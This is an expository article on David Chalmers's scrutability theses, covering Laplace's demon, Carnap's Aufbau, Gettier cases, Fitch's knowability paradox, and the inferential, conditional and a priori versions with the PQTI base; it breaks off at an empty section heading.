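# Inferential, conditional and a priori scrutability: what follows from a complete description of the world

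## Working out all truths from a few basic ones

In the theory of knowledge, a truth is scrutable from a set of more basic truths if someone who knew the basic ones and could reason without limit could work it out. A scrutability thesis is the claim that one fairly small set of basic truths, the *base*, is enough to work out all the rest. For example, someone who knew what every particle in a kitchen was doing would presumably not need to be told that the water in the kettle was boiling. The philosopher David Chalmers defends the idea at length in *Constructing the World* (2012). He had worked out some of it earlier with Frank Jackson in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation* (2001), where they asked whether ordinary truths about large objects follow from the truths of microphysics by reasoning alone.

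### Laplace's demon

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew, at one moment, every force in nature and the position of every item in it. If the intellect could also reason well enough to analyse all this, Laplace wrote, then for it "nothing would be uncertain", whether in the future or the past. Philosophers call this being Laplace's demon. Chalmers turns the idea into a claim about propositions. The demon is in a position to know whether any proposition it can entertain is true, including the proposition that the left-wing candidate will win tomorrow's election.

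The demon Laplace described knows too little to work out all truths. It knows the laws and the state of the world at a single moment, but quantum mechanics seems to allow more than one future to follow from the same moment, so the election could still go to any of the candidates. Many philosophers also hold that a demon that had never seen colours could know all of physics without knowing what it is like to see red. And a complete chronicle of the universe does not indicate which moment is "now" or which individual is "I", so a demon that had one might still not know that today is Tuesday.

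Chalmers's remedy is to give the demon more information, including the distribution of physical entities through all of space and time, the truths about conscious experience (or the principles that govern it), and the demon's own location. Some would add principles of mathematics or morality. Chalmers concedes that this makes the demon's powers of prediction much less impressive. The demon is now told how the particles move in the polling stations and counting rooms during the election, and has only to recognise from this that the left-wing candidate won. The remaining thesis is about getting from one description of the world to another, and has little to do with predicting the future.

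Another difficulty is that the demon is part of the world it describes. If the actual world contains no such demons, then "there are no Laplacean demons" is a truth that no demon could know. If the world does contain one, its mind must be as complex as the whole universe, despite being only part of it, and the demon could predict its own next action and then do something else. Chalmers avoids these problems by placing the demon outside the world and having it reason in conditionals, such as "if these basic truths hold, then the left-wing candidate wins." Versions of the scrutability thesis differ partly over whether the reasoner must know the basic truths or only reason from them conditionally.

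### Carnap and the trouble with definitions

Earlier philosophers who hoped to build everything from a few basic elements mostly expected to do so through definitions. Leibniz wrote of an alphabet of human thoughts, a catalogue of concepts too simple to define. Locke at one point reduced the simplest ideas to eight.

Rudolf Carnap pushed the programme to its limit in *Der logische Aufbau der Welt* (1928), or the *Aufbau* for short. He allowed himself the vocabulary of logic and, as Chalmers explains in *From the Aufbau to the Canberra Plan*, one primitive besides: a relation *R* of recollected similarity between experiences, where an experience is roughly a momentary slice of someone's stream of consciousness. From chains and circles of similar experiences Carnap defined particular sensory qualities, such as a shade of red. From those he defined space and time, then bodies, then behaviour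 as the motion of bodies, then other people's mental states in terms of their behaviour, and eventually culture. One long "world-sentence" was to state how *R* links all the experiences there are. For a toy world with just two unlike experiences it would read

$$\exists x\,\exists y\,\big(Rxx \wedge Ryy \wedge \neg Rxy \wedge \neg Ryx \wedge x \neq y \wedge \forall w\,(w = x \vee w = y)\big)$$

In words, there are exactly two things, and each resembles itself but not the other. Every truth was supposed to follow logically from the world-sentence and the definitions. Chalmers calls this relation *definitional scrutability*. A sentence is definitionally scrutable from a base if it follows logically from sentences in the base together with adequate definitions.

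Critics objected that the base contained too little. Late in the book Carnap tried to do without even *R*, so that the world-sentence would state only that *some* relation links the things in this pattern. The mathematician Max Newman pointed out, as Carnap also noticed, that if any set of pairs counts as a relation, some relation will fit the pattern in any world with the right number of things. The sentence therefore fixes only how many things exist. Carnap answered that only "natural" relations should count, and that "natural" is itself a word of logic, but this convinced few people. Objections to the base are easy to meet by enlarging it, as Chalmers does, with words for particular sensory qualities, say, or for space and time.

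Enlarging the base does not solve the problem with definitions. A good definition cannot pick out the right things merely by coincidence. If all bachelors happened to be untidy men and all untidy men bachelors, "untidy man" would still not define "bachelor". So philosophers test a proposed definition on imagined cases as well as real ones, and definitions of ordinary words nearly always fail. The linguist Anna Wierzbicka analyses "X lied to Y" as meaning roughly that X told Y something X knew to be untrue, in order to make Y believe it, and that people disapprove of doing this. Yet a person can lie without caring whether the hearer believes the lie. Even "unmarried man" is doubtful as a definition of "bachelor", because a man in a long domestic partnership may be unmarried but does not clearly count as a bachelor. Chalmers allows that somebody may yet find an adequate definition of "chair"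 or "happy", but he expects it would be so unwieldy that it would hardly resemble a definition in the traditional sense.

### The Gettier case

The best-known definition to fail is that of knowledge as justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published counterexamples to it. In one, Smith has good reason to believe that Jones owns a Ford. From this he validly infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, though he has no idea where Brown is. In fact Jones has just sold the car, and Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's conclusion is true and he has good grounds for it, but he does not know it. One proposed repair added the requirement that the belief not rest essentially on a falsehood. But someone who looks at the one real barn in a district full of fake ones, and takes it for a barn, meets that requirement and still seems not to know that it is one. Definitions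 eventually grew to fourteen clauses, and philosophers still found counterexamples.

Chalmers points out that even though the definitions failed, readers could judge each case from its description. Let *G* be the description of Smith's situation, and let *K* be the sentence "Smith knows that Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona". *G* does not contain the word "know" or any near-synonym. Readers of *G* can nevertheless judge that *K* is false, and they do so without a definition of knowledge, since nobody has a satisfactory one. The falsity of *K* therefore follows from *G* without a definition to connect the two. Similarly, "there is a red ball" entails "there is a coloured ball", although no one could define "coloured" in terms of "red".

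If anything, definitions depend on verdicts about cases. Philosophers rejected one definition of knowledge after another because each conflicted with their verdict on some case, so they trusted the verdicts more than the definitions.

An opponent may suspect that a hidden definition of knowledge still guides the verdict on Smith, or at least a short rule, such as that a belief inferred solely from a false belief is never knowledge. Chalmers allows that there may be a hidden definition, but people have reason to accept the verdict whether or not anyone ever finds it. The short rule does fit Smith's case. However, the list of conditions sufficient for somebody to *have* knowledge seems to have no end. If it did end, philosophers would have their definition.

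Timothy Williamson raised the subtler worry that short stories of this type leave gaps. Smith might have evidence that the story omits. The word "alone" in the telling above closes that gap for the question of whether Smith knows, but if the background were strange enough, he might still lack good grounds for his belief. Chalmers replies that a full enough description would settle the matter, which seems right. It also means that the familiar evidence for scrutability comes from descriptions a few lines long, whereas the thesis concerns complete descriptions, and nobody has judged a case from one of those.

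### The a priori and the ideal reasoner

Chalmers expresses the link between description and verdict as "If *G*, then not *K*", and reads it as a *material conditional*, which is false only when its first part is true and its second part false. A person can know this conditional without knowing whether Smith exists. They only need to rule out that *G* and *K* are both true, which seems to require no observation, just a grasp of the concept of knowledge and some reflection. Chalmers therefore takes the conditional to be *a priori*. He uses conditionals of this kind in place of Carnap's definitions. A sentence *S* is a priori scrutable from a class of sentences *C* if there is a conjunction *D* of sentences in *C* such that "If *D*, then *S*" is a priori.

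The excursus *Varieties of Apriority* (2012) defines the term more carefully. A sentence is a priori for a person who is in a position to know it with justification independent of experience. Experience can supply the concepts and help to cause the steps of a deduction, but it cannot serve as evidence. Perhaps nobody could have the concepts needed to think that red is red without having seen something red, for example, but the sentence could still be a priori. Introspection counts as experience here, because otherwise "I believe that I am Australian" would be a priori for any Australian who introspected, and would then follow from any base. Some philosophers doubt that anything is a priori in this sense, usually because of W. V. Quine's attack on the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact. Chalmers devotes a chapter to rebutting that attack.

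The reasoner is idealized too. Real speakers make mistakes with sums like 68 + 57, an example from Chalmers's slides *Concepts and the Scrutability of Truth*, but he requires only that they could get the answer right with enough reflection. He also idealizes well beyond human limits. Even if no possible being could construct a proof of more than a million steps, a theorem that needs a longer proof would still count as a priori, because the proof exists and provides a warrant for accepting the theorem that nobody could ever use. No human failure to work something out counts against the thesis, which makes it hard to refute but also impossible to test directly. Its defenders have to argue about what ideal reasoning *would* yield.

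Versions of the scrutability thesis can also differ in how sure the reasoner must be. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Someone who checked many even numbers and generalised would have some a priori justification for the conjecture, but would not have ruled out an exception among larger numbers. Chalmers calls a priori knowledge *conclusive* when it rules out every such possibility. He thinks the scrutability thesis is interesting even without conclusive knowledge, but he wants such knowledge for his theory of meaning and believes an ideal reasoner could have it.

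### How small the base has to be

Every truth follows from the set of all truths, so the thesis is trivial unless the base is limited. Chalmers requires the base to be *compact*. Its sentences must draw on a small number of *families* of expressions, each with a common subject matter, such as fundamental physics or conscious experience. He counts families instead of single words because describing the varieties of experience alone might take infinitely many words. Fewer than ten or so families would be ideal, he writes, and twenty would be acceptable, but more than a hundred "would be pushing things". In spirit, though not by official definition, this requirement excludes nearly all everyday words, including names like "London", natural kind terms like "kangaroo" and artifact terms like "table". Truths about kangaroos, for example, should be derived from the base rather than included in it.

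Limiting the base to a small vocabulary is not enough, because there are at least two ways to cheat. The base could use names for propositions and the phrase "is true", so that each truth follows from the statement that the corresponding proposition is true. Or a code could pack all the truths of English into a single real number φ, and the base could consist of the one truth that φ equals such-and-such. An ideal reasoner could perhaps recover every truth from either base, but we would learn nothing about how truths in one vocabulary bear on truths in another.

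Chalmers bans these *trivializing mechanisms* without defining them, and he also leaves the notion of a family to intuition. These gaps would seriously weaken his case if it depended on borderline examples, but the base he defends, which he calls PQTI, is limited to physics, experience, words such as "I" and "now", and a clause to the effect that there is nothing more.

### Scenarios and intensions

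If "knowledge" has no definition, people who understand the word must have grasped something else. Chalmers takes it to be an ability: given enough information about a case, and enough thought, they can tell whether the word applies. He adapts a device from Carnap's later book *Meaning and Necessity* (1947) to represent this. The *intension* of an expression is a function from scenarios to what the expression applies to in each of them. A scenario, in the words of *The Nature of Epistemic Space*, is "a maximally specific way things might be", and for present purposes it has to be one that no amount of a priori reasoning could rule out. The intension of a sentence takes each scenario to a truth-value:

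$$I_S : \text{scenarios} \to \{\text{true}, \text{false}\}$$

The intension of "bachelor" takes each scenario to a set of individuals, namely those who are bachelors if that scenario is the actual one.

The word "water" illustrates the idea. Nobody can tell a priori what water is made of. In a scenario where the clear liquid in the rivers and lakes is H₂O, "water is H₂O" is true. In another scenario, the liquid looks and behaves the same but is some other compound, which philosophers call XYZ, and there "water is XYZ" is true. A competent speaker could reach both conclusions before any chemist had found out which scenario is actual.

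A counterexample can refute a definition but not an intension, because the intension is a function and the counterexample is one of its values. "Justified true belief" is then an approximation to the intension of "knowledge", right in most cases, and adding a clause about falsehoods gives a closer one. An endless series of longer and longer definitions may converge on the intension even though none of them is right in every case. Chalmers treats Saul Kripke's arguments about names in the same way. Kripke denied that "Gödel" is equivalent to "the man who proved the incompleteness of arithmetic", because Gödel might turn out to have stolen the proof. To see the force of this argument, one has to consider a scenario in which the proof was stolen and judge that Gödel is the thief. That judgement is itself an instance of working out a truth from a description.

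However, intensions are not independent evidence for scrutability. According to Chalmers's *Glossary (for Constructing the World)*, a sentence's intension is true at a scenario if the sentence is scrutable from a canonical specification of that scenario. Anyone who doubts scrutability therefore has the same reason to doubt that sentences have intensions as he describes them.

### Which truths the main arguments cover

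In its most general form, the thesis covers all truths. Chalmers's core arguments concern only what he calls *ordinary truths*, which are positive truths about the macroscopic natural world, as uttered by a normal adult human. An example is that water boils at 100 degrees. A truth is positive if adding something to the world could not make it false. "There are no ghosts" is not positive, because adding a ghost would make it false. Ordinary truths exclude mathematical, moral and metaphysical truths, as well as truths about minds, societies and what is possible or necessary.

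Chalmers argues for these subject by subject. When it seems that the truths of some subject can't be worked out from the base, he has several ways to respond. He can deny that a problematic sentence has a determinate truth-value, which is one option for the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute. He can assume that the ideal reasoner has greater powers. If neither works, he can add to the base, for instance by including the word "ought" to cover moral truths. This last option means that no single subject could refute the general thesis, and only the limit on the number of families keeps the thesis from being empty. The claim about ordinary truths is riskier, and so more informative, because it specifies a particular base.

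Gettier's example lies outside the class, because whether Smith knows something is a truth about a mind. The example makes it plausible that a truth can follow from a description without a definition, but we need a separate argument to show that the boiling of water follows from physics and experience.

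## Three versions of the thesis and how they differ

Whether truths about physics and experience imply that some water is boiling depends partly on which of three relations is meant. In what Chalmers calls inferential scrutability, a person who learned these base truths could then work out that the water is boiling. In conditional scrutability, the person only supposes that the base truths hold, and uses whatever else they know to work out what would then be the case. A priori scrutability is the strictest version, because the person supposes the base truths and relies on no evidence from experience.

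### The definitions

Let *C* be a set of sentences, *S* another sentence and *s* a person, called the subject. Someone in a position to know something needs no more evidence for it, only enough reasoning.

- *S* is *inferentially scrutable* from *C* for *s* if *s* would be in a position to know *S*, were *s* to learn that *C* holds.
- *S* is *conditionally scrutable* from *C* for *s* if *s* is in a position to know that if *C* holds, *S* holds.
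- *S* is *a priori scrutable* from *C* if the material conditional "If *C*, then *S*" is a priori.

Suppose *C* describes how every molecule in Ann's kettle is moving, and *S* is "The water in the kettle is boiling." If *S* is inferentially scrutable for Ann, she could work out *S* after being told *C*. If it is conditionally scrutable, she can work out now, without knowing how the molecules are moving, that if they are moving as *C* describes, then the water is boiling. She may use her school physics to do so. If *S* is a priori scrutable from *C*, working out that conditional doesn't require school physics.

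The "if" differs between the last two definitions. *Scrying an Indeterminate World* (Turner 2014) states the conditional version with an indicative conditional, the ordinary "if" of English, and the a priori version with a material conditional. This matters because a material conditional is true whenever its first half is false or its second half is true. Ann knows that her kettle is not full of sand, so she knows the material conditional "If the kettle is full of sand, the water in it is boiling." She would reject the same sentence if the "if" had its ordinary meaning. If the conditional version used the material "if", *S* would be conditionally scrutable from *C* for anyone who already knew *S* or knew that *C* was false, so conditional scrutability would not show whether *C* supports *S*.

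The *Introduction* to *Constructing the World* (2012) turns each scrutability relation into a thesis about all truths. According to each version, there is a compact class of truths from which every true proposition is scrutable. The versions differ in what a *Laplacean intellect*, a reasoner as powerful as Laplace's demon, could do with that class.

- Inferential Scrutability: an intellect who knew all the truths in the class would be in a position to know *p*.
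- Conditional Scrutability: an intellect would be in a position to know that if the truths in the class obtain, then *p*.
- A Priori Scrutability: an intellect would be in a position to know that same conditional a priori.

All three have the form

$$\exists C\,\big(C \text{ is compact} \wedge \forall p\,(p \text{ is true} \rightarrow p \text{ is scrutable from } C)\big)$$

and the order of the quantifiers is important. A single class has to serve for every truth. If each truth could have a class of its own, "London is foggy" would follow from the class whose only member is "London is foggy", and the thesis would be empty.

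### The demon inside the world

Inferential Scrutability is closest to what Laplace wrote. But only truths can be known, so a demon that knows the base truths must live in the world they describe, and must therefore know about itself too. *Introduction* lists three kinds of paradox that result, about complexity, prediction and knowability.

The paradox of complexity is that the demon's mind must be as complex as the whole universe, even though it is only part of that universe. A very repetitive universe might be easier to summarize, but ours may not be repetitive enough, and the summary would also have to cover the demon's own thoughts about the summary.

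For the paradox of prediction, imagine a lamp wired to the demon. The lamp comes on if the demon announces that it will stay off, and stays off if the demon announces that it will come on. No announcement about the lamp can be correct, however much the demon knows. The demon could still predict the lamp correctly if it kept the prediction to itself. But the demon knows its own predictions, so if it is disposed to do the opposite of whatever it predicts it will do, it cannot predict its own action correctly even in private.

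These two paradoxes depend on how the demon is built or behaves, but the paradox of knowability requires only a truth that the demon never comes to know.

### Fitch's argument

The *knowability thesis* is the claim that every truth could be known by somebody. Many philosophers who tie truth to evidence have held something like it. In 1963 the logician Frederic Fitch published a short argument against it, which an anonymous referee had sent him in 1945. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002), the referee was identified sixty years later as the logician Alonzo Church.

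Write *Kp* for "somebody at some time knows that *p*", and ◇ for "it is possible that". The knowability thesis is then

$$\forall p\,(p \rightarrow \Diamond Kp)$$

Now take a truth that nobody ever knows. Perhaps a certain oak had an even number of leaves one morning in the year 1400, and nobody ever counted them. Let *P* be "The oak had an even number of leaves that morning", and let *Q* be "*P*, and no one knows that *P*", or *P* ∧ ¬*KP*. *Q* is true. By the knowability thesis, somebody could know it:

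$$\Diamond K(P \wedge \neg KP)$$

Suppose that somebody does know it. The argument continues:

$$
\begin{aligned}
&1.\quad K(P \wedge \neg KP) && \text{supposition}\\
&2.\quad KP \wedge K\neg KP && \text{whoever knows a conjunction knows both halves}\\
&3.\quad KP \wedge \neg KP && \text{whatever anyone knows is true}\\
&4.\quad \neg K(P \wedge \neg KP) && \text{line 3 is a contradiction, so the supposition is false}\\
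&5.\quad \Box \neg K(P \wedge \neg KP) && \text{what logic alone proves is necessary}\\
&6.\quad \neg \Diamond K(P \wedge \neg KP) && \text{what is necessarily false is not possible}
\end{aligned}
$$

Anyone who knew *Q* would know that the number of leaves was even, and then it would be false that no one knows this. Line 6 contradicts the knowability thesis. So if there is a truth that nobody ever knows, there is also a truth that nobody *could* know. It follows that if every truth is knowable, every truth is known to somebody at some time, which is absurd.

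Some defenders of the knowability thesis change the logic. Intuitionists, who do not accept that "not not *p*" implies *p*, can accept that there are no unknown truths without having to conclude that all truths are known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no consensus on whether or where the proof goes wrong. Assessing the scrutability theses does not require settling this, because the standard proof already separates them.

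*Q* is not inferentially scrutable from any base rich enough to settle *P*. A demon that came to know such a base could work out that the number of leaves was even, but doing so would make *Q* false. The complete base has the same problem. Let *D* be the conjunction of all the base truths, and suppose that nobody in the actual history of the world ever believes *D*. Then, as Chalmers points out, *D* specifies a world in which nobody believes *D*. If anyone came to believe *D*, it would be false, so nobody could know it.

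This could make the inferential relation trivial. On the standard account, a counterfactual is automatically true when its antecedent is impossible. If no subject could know *D*, then every sentence, true or false, would be inferentially scrutable from *D*. Fitch faced much the same problem when he analysed value in terms of what a person would desire if they knew some truth. He restricted his analysis to knowable truths because an unknowable one would have made it trivial.

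Chalmers likewise sets apart *Fitchian truths*, which he defines in his glossary as truths whose truth-value would change if someone properly investigated them. *Q* is an example, and so is "Nobody has ever wondered about the leaves on that oak." The inferential version can cover at most the truths that are not Fitchian. The problem of the unknowable base remains, but for many truths about kettles and oaks a subject would need only part of the base, and that part may well be knowable.

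### How the conditional version escapes

A demon that reasons in conditionals can ask what holds if *D* does, without believing *D* or appearing in it. The simplest case that separates the versions is "There are no Laplacean demons". No demon could learn this, so it is not inferentially scrutable. But a demon in another world, given a description of everything there is and a clause stating that there is nothing more, could work out that if the description holds, there are no demons.

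*Q* is conditionally scrutable for the same reason. Suppose somebody knows that if *D* holds, then *P* is true and no one knows it. The first steps of Fitch's argument now give

$$K\big(D \rightarrow (P \wedge \neg KP)\big) \;\vdash\; K(D \rightarrow P) \wedge K(D \rightarrow \neg KP)$$

and there they stop. To get *KP* from "*K*(*D* → *P*)", somebody would have to know *D* as well, and nobody does. A reasoner who works out that the oak had an even number of leaves *if D* has not learned anything about the oak. They could do the same with some other description, on which the number was odd.

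The conditional version therefore does not imply that people can find out about the distant past or remote galaxies. The base may include truths that nobody will ever discover, such as where every particle was in 1400. Someone who knows "if *D*, then *Q*" can use it to come to know *Q* only if they can also know *D*.

Chalmers considers an attempt to revive Fitch's paradox with the verb "scry", defined as deriving something from the base truths, and the sentence "*P*, and I do not scry that *P*". If scrying means deriving something from the base truths of *our* world, then a person in another world can scry a sentence that is false there. Scrying then does not guarantee truth, and Fitch's argument needs a verb that does. If scrying means deriving something from the base truths of the reasoner's own world, nobody can scry the sentence. But the conditional and a priori versions require only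 that a truth follow from the base truths of the world where it is true, wherever the reasoning takes place.

Vague sentences require a small change to the thesis, and Chalmers prefers to limit it to *determinate* truths. Suppose a man is a borderline case of baldness. On some theories of vagueness, "Either he is bald or he is not" is true even though neither half is determinately true. If every truth were scrutable, an ideal reasoner could work out one half or the other, but it is hard to believe that reasoning could turn a borderline case into a clear one. Chalmers also considers the sentence "This sentence is not scrutable from *D*", which he treats as a relative of the liar paradox. Any theory on which a sentence is true just when it has some property faces trouble from a sentence stating that it lacks that property, so he leaves this case to whatever solution to the liar is right.

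### What background knowledge contributes

A sentence can be conditionally scrutable from a set of truths without being a priori scrutable from it. Let *C* contain only the truth "The glass holds H₂O", and let *S* be "The glass holds water." Someone who has learned chemistry can know that if the glass holds H₂O, it holds water, so for that person *S* is conditionally scrutable from *C*. *S* is not a priori scrutable from *C*, because reasoning alone cannot rule out the scenario in which rivers and lakes contain the compound XYZ instead of H₂O. If that scenario is actual, a chemist could still have filled one glass with H₂O, and the glass would not hold water.

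The example also shows why the first two definitions mention a subject. An English speaker in 1700 who knew a great deal about water but nothing about hydrogen was not in a position to know the conditional. The relation between *C* and *S* therefore depends on what the person has learned. This is a defect if the thesis is supposed to mean that the base is *enough*, since the person also relies on facts that are not in the base. As the *Introduction* presents Laplace's idea, the demon needs no empirical information besides the basic truths, and this is the reason for moving to the a priori version.

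The obvious remedy in the case of the glass is to add to *C* that H₂O is the clear, drinkable liquid in the rivers and lakes. With enough information of this kind in *C*, knowing the conditional no longer seems to depend on having studied chemistry. The frontloading argument, which Chalmers uses to get from the conditional version to the a priori one, concerns whether this remedy works in every case.

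The inferential relation can also hold where the conditional one does not. Suppose an even number of leaves fell in a wood last night, and a lone botanist counted them and told nobody. Let *C* be "An even number of leaves fell" and let *S* be "Somebody knows that an even number of leaves fell." If Ann came to know *C*, she would be in a position to know *S*, because she herself would be somebody who knew it. So *S* is inferentially scrutable from *C* for Ann. But merely supposing *C* does not make her somebody who knows it, and she has never heard of the botanist, so she cannot know in advance that if an even number fell, somebody knows it did.

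A priori truths are a limiting case because they are a priori scrutable from any base. It is a priori that 57 + 65 = 122, so any material conditional with this sum as its consequent is also a priori. The sum is therefore a priori scrutable even from a base that describes only a kettle.

### Certainty and degrees of belief

Each thesis has an ordinary form, which requires knowledge, and a *conclusive* form, which requires knowledge with certainty. To state the conclusive form of the conditional version exactly, Chalmers uses *credences*, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. The credence cr(*S*|*C*) is a person's confidence in *S* on the supposition that *C* is the case. *S* is conclusively scrutable from *C* in the conditional sense if

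$$cr^*(S \mid C) = 1$$

where the asterisk marks an idealized rational credence, which the next part explains. For ordinary conditional scrutability, it is enough that the credence is high.

Credences make it possible to say how confidence in a material conditional is related to confidence in *S* given *C*. By the rules of probability, when cr(*C*) is greater than 0,

$$cr(C \supset S) = 1 - cr(C \wedge \neg S), \qquad cr(S \mid C) = 1 - \frac{cr(C \wedge \neg S)}{cr(C)}$$

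If a reasoner is certain that *C* is never true without *S*, then cr(*C* ∧ ¬*S*) is 0, so confidence in the material conditional "if *C*, then *S*" and confidence in *S* given *C* both equal 1. Without that certainty, the two can differ widely. For example, if cr(*C*) is 0.001 and cr(*C* ∧ ¬*S*) is 0.0009, confidence in the material conditional is 0.9991, but confidence in *S* given *C* is only 0.1.

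In the a priori version, the base *C* is a complete description of a universe, and any such description is extremely improbable before any evidence comes in. The material conditional from *C* to a sentence *S* is therefore nearly certain whatever *S* is, simply because *C* is probably false. If the credence in *C* is exactly 0, the conditional is certain. So high confidence in the conditional cannot be enough for a priori scrutability, or nearly every sentence would be scrutable from nearly every base. The support has to come from reasoning that leads from *C* to *S* and would still stand if *C* turned out to be true.

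Stating the thesis in terms of credences also assumes that ideal reasoners would agree on those credences. On the Bayesian theory of belief, people revise their credences by a rule of probability as evidence arrives. Chalmers has argued that, on this theory, no evidence could make it rational to revise a scrutability conditional. *Are scrutability conditionals rationally deniable?* (2021) objects that a person could still rationally deny the conditional from the start. Theorems about how ideal reasoners converge might answer this objection, but according to the paper, showing that the theorems apply requires, in effect, assuming scrutability. So the credence formula is useful as a definition, but it gives no independent reason to think that the credence is 1.

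### Doubts about one's own reasoning

A complete description of the world includes a description of the reasoner, and the reasoner may come out of it badly. The excursus *Insulated Idealization and the Problem of Self-Doubt* (2012) describes a man called John and a drug that ruins people's arithmetic. Anyone who has taken it has at most an even chance of being right about a sum. Let *M* be "57 + 65 = 122", and let *U* be "My judgements about *M* have at most a 50 percent chance of being correct." If John learns that he took the drug, it seems irrational for him to remain confident in *M*. And if he has not taken it, but asks himself what to think about *M* on the supposition that he has, the answer seems to be the same:

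$$cr(M \mid U) \leq 0.5$$

Now suppose *U* is true of some real person, and the base is PQTI, which is the base Chalmers defends. PQTI settles that *U* is true, so cr(*U*|PQTI) = 1, but it contains nothing that would restore the person's confidence in *M*. So cr(*M*|PQTI) is also at most 0.5, and a simple truth of arithmetic is not conditionally scrutable.

Adding arithmetic to the base would not fully solve the problem, because another drug could disrupt all reasoning, and many people reason badly without drugs. Chalmers doubts that even an ideal reasoner could rule out *U* with certainty by checking its own work. Even if it could, the reasoner here is *supposing U*, and a supposition overrides any evidence against it. The same problem affects logic. Christensen (2007), in *Does Murphy’s Law Apply in Epistemology?*, asks what an ideal agent should believe about her own perfection. If she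 gives even slight credence to having taken an anti-logic drug, it seems she cannot be fully certain of any logical truth.

Chalmers answers by separating two kinds of rational principle. Ordinary principles of inference let a thinker add 57 and 65 to get 122. *Level-crossing* principles require a thinker to limit their beliefs about a subject in light of their beliefs about their own reliability. Chalmers imagines a thinker, Achilles, who can switch off the level-crossing principles, so he can believe that he is hopeless at arithmetic and still do sums.

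Achilles needs one more restriction. Suppose he believes he has taken a pill that makes all his mathematical beliefs false. If he noticed by introspection that he believed Fermat's Last Theorem, he would infer by ordinary logic that the theorem was false. Chalmers therefore bars him from introspection while he is in this state, and also from perception, since he could work out what he believes by watching his own behaviour.

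The credence cr* is the one that is rational under what Chalmers calls the *insulated idealization*, which sets aside level-crossing principles. A proof that 57 + 65 = 122 supports certainty in *M* even if John has taken the drug and cannot use the proof. So cr*(*M*|*U*) can be 1 while John's ordinary rational credence is 0.5 or less.

Chalmers admits that Achilles is irrational in one respect. But if his reasoning is otherwise perfect, he ends up with at least as many true beliefs as a fully rational thinker would, and with more whenever there is misleading evidence that his reasoning is poor. Ignoring signs of unreliability would be a bad policy for a thinker who makes mistakes. The insulated idealization is a reasonable way to ask what a base supports, which is what the thesis is about. But under this idealization, "conditionally scrutable" no longer describes what a person ought to believe,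 all things considered.

Self-doubt is less of a problem for the other two versions. If *M* is a priori, then so is "If *D*, then *M*", even when *D* describes a world in which the subject has taken the drug. Self-doubt threatens only the subject's certainty about this conditional, so it affects only the conclusive form of the a priori version. On the inferential version, a subject who learned the whole base would learn that they were unreliable about some class of sentences, and should then suspend judgement about those sentences. Chalmers suggests that this may be a Fitchian case, since a proper investigation requires ideal reasoning, which would make "I am unreliable" false. If that does not work, the inferential version can also use the insulated idealization.

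### Other ways the world might be

The theses so far concern only what is actually true. *Generalized scrutability* extends them to every scenario that a priori reasoning cannot rule out. A sentence is *epistemically possible* if its negation is not a priori. In Chalmers's glossary, the generalized thesis is that there is a compact class *C* of sentences such that every epistemically possible sentence *S* is scrutable from some epistemically possible subclass *C*′ of *C*. The members of *C* need not all be true. For example, "Water is XYZ" is false but epistemically possible, so *C* must contain sentences that describe a world where XYZ fills the lakes and from which "Water is XYZ" is scrutable.

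The generalized a priori thesis is stronger than the actual-world thesis because it covers every scenario. A vocabulary adequate for our universe might lack words for things in another scenario. The background knowledge that the conditional version permits may also be false there. For example, a chemist knows that the lakes contain H₂O, but this is false in the XYZ scenario. Chalmers needs the generalized a priori version for his theory of meaning, because an intension assigns a value to a sentence at every scenario.

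The generalized thesis implies the actual-world thesis, but only on the assumption that the language contains a single sentence *W*, perhaps infinitely long, that conjoins all the truths. *W* is true, so it is epistemically possible, and by the generalized a priori thesis it follows from some epistemically possible *C*′. If *C*′ contained a false sentence *F*, then "not *F*" would be one of the truths in *W* and would follow a priori from *C*′. *C*′ would then contradict itself a priori and would not be epistemically possible. So *C*′ contains only truths, and every truth follows from it. Without a sentence like *W*, the definition guarantees only that each truth follows from some possible description, which might describe a different world.

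### Which version implies which

The a priori version is the most demanding about evidence, and the *Introduction* sometimes calls it simply "the scrutability thesis". But the versions do not form a simple ladder, because the inferential version fails for Fitchian truths that the others can cover. Almost every step from one version to another needs an assumption:

| If this version holds | then so does this one | on the assumption that |
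|---|---|---|
| A priori | Conditional | the support for the material conditional does not come from the improbability of the base |
| Conditional | Inferential | the subject could come to know the base, and learning it would neither change whether *S* is true nor remove the background knowledge |
| Inferential | Conditional | the conclusion does not depend on the subject's having *learned* the base, as it does with the leaves |
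| Conditional | A priori | the subject can move all the evidence behind the conditional into the base, and the base stays compact |
| Conclusive form of any version | Ordinary form of the same version | (none needed) |
| Generalized a priori | A priori for the actual world | a single sentence can conjoin all truths |

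## Physics and experience in the base

Every version of the thesis needs a base, and its plausibility depends on what the base contains. Two of the four parts of PQTI are brief. T is the claim that there is nothing further, and I gives the reasoner's identity and the current time. Nearly all truths about ordinary things such as kettles and oaks therefore have to come from P, the physics, and Q, the truths about conscious experience.

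### What P and Q contain

P contains microphysical truths, which describe the fundamental entities of physics (perhaps particles, waves or fields), their properties and their distribution through space and time. They use the language of a completed physics, which does not yet exist. P also contains macrophysical truths, which describe the shape, mass and position of larger things. Finally, it includes the laws of nature and truths about counterfactual dependence, meaning what would happen if things were different. A sugar lump that is never put in tea is still soluble, and to know this a reasoner has to know what the lump would do in tea.

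The macrophysical truths use only physical vocabulary. P describes a kettle only as a region with a certain shape and density. As deRosset (2015) points out in *Review of David Chalmers’s Constructing the World*, P also has no word for mud.

Chalmers and Jackson, who used an earlier version of this base, declined to define "physics", but they stipulated that if anything mental turns out to be fundamental, it does not count as part of physics. Otherwise, if a future physics included consciousness among its basic quantities, it would be true by definition that experience follows from physics.

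Q specifies exactly what it is like to be each conscious subject at each moment. It describes experiences by their character alone, so it could include "Ann has an experience as of something round and red" but not "Ann sees a tomato", which also concerns what is causing her experience. Q also contains the regularities that link experience to physics, such as a certain brain state going with an experience of red.

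Without these regularities, a complete list of brain states and a complete list of experiences might not show which brain goes with which experience. Leuenberger (2019), in *Structural problems for reductionism*, raises a related problem for vocabularies in general. Even if every truth in each of two vocabularies follows from a base, true sentences that mix the two may not. He argues that Chalmers, who tests one vocabulary at a time, never deals with these mixed sentences. For physics and experience, at least, the base already contains many of these mixed sentences.

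### Physics without experience

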